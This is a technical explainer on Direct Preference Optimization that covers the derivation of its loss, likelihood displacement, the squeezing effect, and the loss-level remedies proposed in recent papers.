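# Optimisation, sampling and token-level credit assignment in preference-based fine-tuning

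## What a pairwise preference loss specifies and what it leaves open

Preference-based fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one a judge preferred. Developers apply it to models that already produce fluent text, to bring their answers closer to a standard that is easier to recognise than to write down. Many other methods start from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper of the same name as a replacement for a longer procedure based on reinforcement learning. The developers of Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B all used DPO or a variant of it (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

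A loss is the number that training reduces. For a given pair, the DPO loss depends on the model only through how much more likely the better response has become relative to the worse one. Two models can have the same value for this quantity and still behave quite differently, because the formula does not specify the path the optimiser takes, which responses are compared, how text is sampled from the finished model, or how credit for the preference is divided among tokens.

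### Tokens, log-probabilities and pairs

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products are minute, so practitioners work with natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

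$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, and here means the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses. A response of 20 tokens, each with a probability of about 37 per cent, has a log-probability of −20, or roughly one chance in 485 million. A good response can have a probability this low because any exact wording of an answer is improbable.

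In pretraining, the optimiser raises the log-probability of each next token over trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning does the same on a much smaller set of prompts with good responses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes both stages with one coefficient per token, which is always 1. The model is therefore trained to imitate every token with equal weight, and the data do not mark any response as worse than another.

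In the standard recipe for preference pairs, developers draw two responses to the same prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model and ask a person which is better. Lambert notes that in most of the popular datasets, another language model now judges the responses. The preferred response is $y_w$ (winner) and the rejected one is $y_l$ (loser). A single prompt can yield several pairs. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and formed all six pairs from each set of four.

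### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from such labels one needs an assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

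Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one unit gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two gives it 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is convenient but may not fit language. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that the model came from matching players in games, and that it is unclear whether it suits responses when most are compared with so few others. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition that preferences must satisfy: for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to C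 must equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C. Suppose judges prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often. Bradley-Terry then requires them to prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. If they do so only 73 per cent of the time, their ranking is still consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce their choices, however large the network that produces the scores.

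The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the model in two stages. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. They then train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$; it is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. The coefficient β sets the price of separation. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses on which it learned, and without a penalty the policy may collapse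 onto a few high-scoring answers.

The standard optimiser for this objective is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It samples responses from a recent copy of the policy and estimates an advantage for each token, which is how much better the outcome looks than a second network, the value model, predicted. It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. If an update has already moved a token's probability too far in the favoured direction, clipping sets that token's gradient to zero. In RLHF, each token's reward includes the KL penalty. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. Developers often use GRPO in reinforcement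 learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward is a check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Unlike DPO, both methods have to generate new text throughout training.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same KL-regularised objective and solves it on paper. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the policy. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of

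$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)$$

Now define a normalising constant, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and use it to build a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big)$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward over β, then normalised. The reweighting is strong when β is small. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 22,000.

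The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry probability needs only $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical in the two rewards, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the observed label yields the DPO loss:

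$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here Δ is the margin. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for a single response is its implicit reward. The policy therefore also serves as a reward model, so no separate one is needed. The loss takes a few lines of code, and developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once, before training. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for one summarisation task.

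### What the gradient does

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters θ alter the loss fastest. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference terms drop out because that model is frozen. For one pair, then,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

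Since the optimiser steps against the gradient, the bracket pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong verdict under the current implicit reward. At the start of training the policy and the reference are the same model, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. With β = 0.1, a pair that the model has moved the wrong way, to a margin of −20, gets a weight of 0.88. At a margin of +50 the weight is below 0.01 and the pair contributes almost nothing. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, it produced summaries that repeated one word over and over.

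Raising the probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one both change the same parameters, so the two effects interfere. As a result, the preferred response can be less likely after a training step than before it, which is called likelihood displacement.

### Two runs with the same loss

Suppose the reference model gives each response in a pair a log-probability of −20, and two training runs with β = 0.1 end as follows.

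| | Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | −20 → −15 | −20 → −20 | 5 | 0.474 |
| Run B | −20 → −40 | −20 → −45 | 5 | 0.474 |

The margin is 5 − 0 = 5 in run A and −20 − (−25) = 5 in run B. Both losses are therefore $-\log\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$, down from 0.693 at the start, and both pairs now carry the same weight in the gradient. But the preferred response became about 148 times more likely in run A and about 485 million times less likely in run B. If the response is 20 tokens long, its typical token has a probability of 47 per cent after run A and 14 per cent after run B. Probabilities must sum to one, so other responses have gained probability in run B, and the loss contains no term that refers to them. The two responses lost a negligible amount of probability, but a network shares its parameters across all responses, so such a large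 change in log-probability is unlikely to stay confined to these two.

The pairwise loss does not change when the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same constant, which *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls likelihood underdetermination. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as having one equation for two unknowns. In its example, the loss is at its minimum whenever the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet that condition, as does any smaller pair in the same ratio, however close to zero. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the loss is also asymmetric, since driving the rejected response's probability close to zero gives the lowest loss whatever happens to the preferred one.

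In the original objective, β holds the policy near the reference by weighting a KL divergence averaged over everything the policy might produce. In the DPO loss, β only multiplies the margin, so it does not rule out run B. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that DPO restrains the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but leaves each probability free to drift from the reference. The derivation itself is sound. If the data compared every possible response with every other, the margins and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would fix the policy completely. Guo and colleagues attribute the problem to applying the derivation to a real dataset, which covers only a handful of responses per prompt.

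Wills and colleagues prove that a near-optimal loss implies near-optimal "contextual preference accuracy", which they define as the share of pairs in which training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. This guarantee is modest, because the preferred response can still be less probable than the rejected one. If the reference model gave them log-probabilities of −30 and −20 respectively, a margin of 5 would leave the rejected response 148 times more probable.

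### What the formula leaves to other choices

Whether training ends nearer to run A or run B depends on the path. When each pair has a definite label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum, so the endpoint depends on the step size and on when training stops. The path can also change direction. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports preferred responses that became more likely early in training and less likely later.

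The formula also takes the pairs as given. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the policy that minimises the loss when preferred responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones from $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Changing the sampler, the distribution the responses are drawn from, changes the target of training even when the loss, β and the reference model stay fixed. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats the sampler and the reference model separately in IPO, a relative of DPO whose optimal policy can be written explicitly as a function of the preferences, the sampler and the reference model.

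The frequency of each comparison also matters, because the closed-form solution assumes a policy that can represent any distribution, and no real network can. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows the consequence with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. Its toy model has one parameter, and raising the probability of the first response necessarily lowers that of the second. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO correctly learns to favour the first, but this lowers the probability of the second, which is the best of the three. The average reward ends below its starting point, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors beyond those Bradley-Terry predicts.

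The loss does not specify decoding, the procedure that turns a model's token probabilities into text. DPO computes its loss on existing responses, while a user of the finished model receives new text. Whoever deploys the model decides whether to take the most likely token at each step or draw one at random, and how much randomness to allow. The same trained model can give different answers under different settings, and the preference data provide no basis for choosing between those settings.

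The margin is a sum over tokens and the loss depends only on the total, so the loss also leaves open how much each token contributes. Run A's gain of 5 could consist of 0.25 on each of 20 tokens, or it could come from a single token whose probability rose from 0.25 per cent to 37 per cent while the others did not change. The label does not distinguish the first case, a general shift of style, from the second, a single decisive word. Wang and colleagues observe that the DPO coefficient is the same for every token of a response, so a factual error and the comma after it receive equal weight. The updates can still differ, because the coefficient multiplies a gradient that varies from token to token. DPO can also be read at the token level, with each token's log-ratio acting as its own reward.

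### Lists, ratings and single labels

Other losses change the form of the label. When a judge ranks several responses at once, the Plackett-Luce model replaces Bradley-Terry. It treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of the remainder. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that with two responses this reduces to the DPO loss. A longer list constrains more of the differences between responses, but a constant added to all their log-probabilities still cancels. Soft labels, which record a preference of, say, 90 per cent instead of certainty, give the margin a finite target but also leave the absolute level open. The 20-to-1 example of Asadi and colleagues uses soft labels.

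Unpaired losses go further on this point. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, and noise contrastive alignment (NCA) learns from numerical ratings. Guo and colleagues keep the DPO framework but treat all the unlabelled responses to a prompt as one large extra response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. The loss then reflects a fall in the probability of both responses in a pair. This resolves much of the difference between run A and run B, but leaves open which responses to label, how to set the optimiser and how to decode. A rating or a thumbs-down on a whole response, like a comparison, also doesn't show how much each token contributed to the judgement. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also catalogues methods that use feedback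 on single steps or tokens, which need either finer labels or a rule for dividing up the coarse ones.

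## Why preferred responses can become less likely during training

In real training, as in the invented Run B, both responses often lose probability while the loss improves. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier works that report this. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when the training loss over a dataset and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in that dataset are both lower at the end of training than at the start.

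When preferred responses lose probability, other responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, such as a paraphrase of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as a reply with the opposite meaning. The log-probabilities of the preference pair do not distinguish these cases, so one has to examine the trained model's outputs, which are hard to classify when they are long and free-form. The clearest experiments therefore use prompts for which good and bad answers are easy to tell apart.

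### When a training step lowers the preferred response

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters by some positive amount $c$ along $g_w - g_l$. If the step is small, the two log-probabilities change by

$$\delta_w \approx c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \delta_l \approx c\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

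The difference between the two changes is $c\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin grows. The preferred response still loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This dot product measures how much an update that raises one response's probability also raises the other's. When it is large, lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred response's.

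Preference datasets contain many pairs with this kind of overlap. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of model-written answers that GPT-4 ranked. Both answers report that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds that he is the protagonist. For a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama 3-8B, the paper reports a positive dot product in 71.4 per cent of UltraFeedback's test pairs. A positive dot product limits how much the preferred response's likelihood rises, and the likelihood falls only if the dot product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$.

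### An example with three tokens

A language model computes its next-token probabilities from a hidden state, a vector that encodes the text so far. Each token in the vocabulary also has a vector, and its dot product with the hidden state is the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the hidden state is (−1, −2), and No is labelled as preferred to Never.

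| Token | Vector | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.488 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | 0 | 0.245 | −3 | 0.024 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.488 |

To widen the log-probability gap between No and Never fastest, the hidden state should move in the direction of No minus Never, which is (1, −1). One full step takes it to (0, −3) and increases the gap from 1 to 3, as intended. But No has become less likely, and Yes is now equally likely. The vectors for No and Never point in broadly the same direction, but Never's is longer, so subtracting it from No's gives a vector that points away from No and towards Yes. A second step of the same size would raise the probability of Yes to 0.88 and lower that of No to 0.12, while increasing the gap between No and Never to 5.

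The length of the step matters too. A quarter of the first step raises the probability of No to 0.691, its highest value. After half a step it is back at 0.665, and it keeps falling as the step gets longer. The preferred token can therefore gain probability at first and lose it later, even if the data and the direction of the update stay the same. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that take both images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred response rose briefly, then declined markedly after step 1,000.

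Razin and colleagues analysed this mechanism in general, treating hidden states as free parameters and training steps as infinitesimally small. For a single pair of one-token responses, the preferred token's log-probability rises less, or falls more, the larger the dot product of the two tokens' vectors. The same happens when other likely tokens line up with the difference between those vectors, and the tokens that line up best gain the most. When Gemma-2B was trained to prefer No over Never, the difference vector had a part along No of length 0.16 and a perpendicular part of length 3.14, so the update had little to do with No itself. The researchers also prove that the preferred token in this setting cannot lose probability if training changes only the token vectors, so the effect depends on the hidden state moving.

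### Experiments on a single prompt

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model would say it. The answer is one token, such as Yes, Sure, No or Never. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this with ten prompts for each model and pair of tokens, and discarded any run in which the loss rose.

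In every setting, the preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 at some stage of training. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes over No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No over Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and Yes gained sharply during training. Earlier papers had attributed this displacement to limited model capacity, to training on many examples or many tokens, or to the supervised stage, but it can occur without any of these. Explanations based on capacity or on the number of examples or tokens do not fit displacement with one prompt and one-token answers. Displacement also occurred in base models that had skipped the supervised stage, although Gemma-2B was the only one of these in which tokens with a different meaning were among those that gained the most probability.

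These numbers measure the largest fall between any two steps of a run, so they can count a fall that only reverses an earlier gain. In OLMo-1B with Yes above No, the token Yes gained 0.87 within five steps, then lost most of that gain. At step 100 it was still 0.18 above its starting point, so there was no displacement from the first step to the last. The alarming result for No above Never was also brief. Yes had gained 0.40 on average by step 5, but by step 25 the largest gain, 0.90, was for the token "no" with a space before it. The result would look catastrophic if training stopped at step 5 but benign if it continued to step 100.

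### The CHES score

For responses of more than one token, the analysis adds the hidden states at each position. Their dot products enter with coefficients between −2 and 2, and on average more than 69 per cent of these are positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. Setting them all to 1 gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

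The score is $H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$, where $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states along the preferred response and $H_l$ is the sum along the rejected one. This formula has the same form as the condition on the gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. For example, if $H_w = (3, 0)$, a rejected response with $H_l = (4, 1)$ scores 12 − 9 = 3, and one with $H_l = (1, 3)$ scores 3 − 9 = −6. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data, with no training.

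Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five levels between the lowest and the highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. The higher a group's scores, the more severe the displacement, and in the low-scoring groups the preferred responses became more likely. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the texts and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not usefully predict displacement. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

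CHES partly measures response length. In current models, nearly all dot products between hidden states are positive (over 99 per cent for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Razin and colleagues therefore use a length-corrected version to filter data.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

An experiment on safety training in the same work has become the standard example of catastrophic displacement. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. They used about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked each one as a refusal or not. Refusals ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties.

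One pass of DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT, and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. No pair in the data ranked a compliant answer above a refusal, but for over 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals, as in the No and Never example. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, produced the same drop.

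Razin and colleagues compared three ways of preventing this. The first adds a supervised term to the loss, which rewards the preferred response directly. The second keeps only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. The third replaces the pairs with "gold" ones, each consisting of a refusal from one of various models and a non-refusal, with labels from human raters. The middle columns give the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses.

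| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Higher than with the supervised term |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

Filtering the data produced more refusals than adding the supervised term, even though the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability under filtering. The size of that loss is therefore a poor measure of the harm. The filtered data contrasted refusal and compliance clearly, so the lost probability presumably went to other refusals.

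One limit of the experiment is that the filter left fewer than 20 pairs, so the model also received less training. That could explain why there was no drop, but not why refusals increased. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs also worked, but the drop returned when more were kept. Razin and colleagues also chose the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss, which favours large shifts. Both models are small, and the data contained only unsafe prompts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still illustrates the danger with one of the original Gemma examples, a request for steps terrorists could take to infiltrate a government agency, so two years of citations have added less independent evidence than it might seem.

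### The squeezing effect

Displacement has a second source that does not depend on similar responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced it to the softmax function. Consider only the half of the update that pushes down a rejected token $l$, and suppose that the hidden state stays fixed. A step of size $\eta$ changes the logits as follows:

$$z_l \to z_l - \eta\,(1 - p_l), \qquad z_i \to z_i + \eta\, p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

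Each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely of these tokens gets the largest increase. Here is the result for four tokens with $\eta = 1$.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.890 | 0.743 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.087 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.021 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

When the step pushes down the unlikely token D, D loses only 0.008 in probability, but A gains 0.090. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. If B is the next word of a good answer, that answer becomes less likely. When the step instead pushes down the likely token A, all three alternatives gain. Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected token's probability always falls and that of its most likely rival always rises. More of the remaining tokens tend to lose probability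 when the distribution is more peaked and the rejected token is less likely.

The proof covers only the negative half of the update, and in DPO the positive half can cancel the effect. When the preferred and rejected tokens follow exactly the same text, the terms in $p_i$ cancel, so the update raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the rejected token's. Squeezing requires the preceding text to differ, as it does after the first word where two responses diverge. It therefore cannot explain the single-token experiments, where the preferred response becomes less likely because the hidden state moves. In long responses, both mechanisms can operate at once.

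Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked 500 prompts, along with the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text. The log-probability of all these responses and texts fell during DPO. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the most likely token at each position in the preferred response. Summed over the response, this rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, faster than supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses. The tokens that gained were ones the model already tended to produce, and they need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains why over-trained models repeat phrases. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the decline steeper. This fits the theory, because longer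 fine-tuning leaves a more peaked distribution.

The theory also suggested a counterintuitive remedy, which is to fine-tune on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. The rejected responses are then no longer improbable, so lowering their probability does less damage to the probabilities of other responses. Before DPO, the model fine-tuned this way won 47 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary version. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 per cent with Claude 3. After six, it won 67 and 54 per cent respectively.

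*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a later study of models that take images, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. The loss on such pairs is small, but DPO's built-in weight often fails to shrink the negative gradient enough. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) distinguishes three patterns that earlier papers tended to conflate: both responses become less likely, probability concentrates on the most confident outputs, and responses that were already unlikely collapse especially severely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and scores each token to identify harmful ones before the update. On-policy data should reduce squeezing, since a model's own samples are seldom improbable, but displacement still occurred in the refusal experiment, which used on-policy pairs.

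### Why some decline is unavoidable

Both mechanisms make displacement look like a defect. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that with the usual choice of reference model a decline is what one should expect. The argument rests on an identity. Average the implicit reward over responses drawn from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

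The average log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, taken over responses sampled from the reference model, is zero at the start of training and negative once the two models differ. For example, if two responses each have probability 0.5 under the reference model, and 0.8 and 0.2 under the policy, their log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92. The average is −0.22 because the first response's log-probability rises by less than the second's falls.

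The average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses has to fall during training. Developers commonly train the reference model on the preferred responses from the same dataset. If it has learned their distribution, the preferred responses are typical draws from it, so their average implicit reward has to fall too. In summarisation runs with Pythia 2.8B, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses declined when supervised fine-tuning came first. Without that stage, the implicit rewards of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

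The identity is exact, but it applies only to the extent that the reference model matches the preferred responses. It also cannot be used to predict how far their probability will fall or which responses will gain it. Displacement occurs without supervised fine-tuning too, so the identity cannot fully explain it. It does show that a good method need not make every preferred response more likely, because a policy that improves on the responses in its data has to move probability away from them.

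### What the negative gradient contributes

If some displacement is harmless, the negative gradient behind it may be useful. Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign in instruction following, since DPO has improved it in many models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tried to measure what the negative half of the update contributes over a whole run. They object to using the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland derived for a single step, to explain a whole run, because the positive half acts at the same time and the balance between the two halves may shift.

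The method starts with the finished model's answers to held-out prompts, called endpoints. At each earlier checkpoint, it computes the gradient that would make the endpoints more likely, and takes the dot product of this gradient with the positive and negative parts of the DPO gradient separately. A dot product above zero means that this part of the DPO gradient is moving the model towards the answers it will eventually give.

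On prompts like those in training, the positive part moved Pythia-2.8B towards its endpoints, and the negative part did not clearly do so. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part led towards the endpoints early in training while the negative part worked against it, and later the two swapped roles. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar switch. When Wang and colleagues used a method with only a negative part, that part led steadily to the endpoints. This agrees with the squeezing account of negative gradients in isolation, and the revision concerns their role in DPO.

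An endpoint is only where the model finished training, so moving away from it is not necessarily bad. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the negative part early in training and, in a separate run, the positive part late in training, when each was pushing the model away from the endpoints. Both changes lowered the win rate. They conclude that the opposing part restrains the other, which is a form of regularisation. In PPO and GRPO, the negative part opposed the positive part throughout training, which they interpret as a way of preserving alternative responses.

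They turned this into a schedule called controlled DPO, which gradually shifts weight from the positive part to the negative. It beat ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers, for all three models they tried, the largest being Llama3-8B. This is somewhat surprising given the ablation, because the schedule weakens the negative part in the same phase where removing it did harm. Perhaps the weakened negative part still has enough of a restraining effect, or the extra weight on the positive part makes up for it, but the results don't show which.

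### Remedies in the loss

The condition on the gradients gives a simple way to compare changes to the loss. A supervised term with weight λ adds $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$ to the change in the preferred response's log-probability, a direct upward push. DPO-Shift leaves the preferred response alone and multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - f\,\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

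The likelihood of the preferred response then changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2 - f\, g_w \cdot g_l$. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.2$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 2$. A step of fixed size gives the following results:

| Factor $f$ | Change in preferred response | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Yang and colleagues prove the general form of this trade-off for one step. The quantity that determines the loss of margin had the expected sign for 81.7 per cent of real pairs. They recommend a factor close to 1, either constant or changing linearly during training. With Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, DPO-Shift raised the probability of preferred responses and won more comparisons than DPO. They also show that displacement under ordinary DPO extends to test data, where the average log-probability of preferred responses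 falls too.

Other proposals constrain the pair differently. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to the lack of normalisation in the implicit reward and adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two responses steady, which directly penalises an outcome like run B. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence in the objective from which DPO is derived with other measures of distance. ACPO constrains the two responses asymmetrically, so that most of the pressure falls on the rejected one. In its experiments, the preferred response's implicit reward rose by about 8.5 and then held level, with a slightly larger separation between the two responses than under DPO. That result is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between likelihood and margin. It does not contradict the theorem behind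 DPO-Shift, which covers only one step with one kind of change, but it suggests that the trade-off may not apply to every method.

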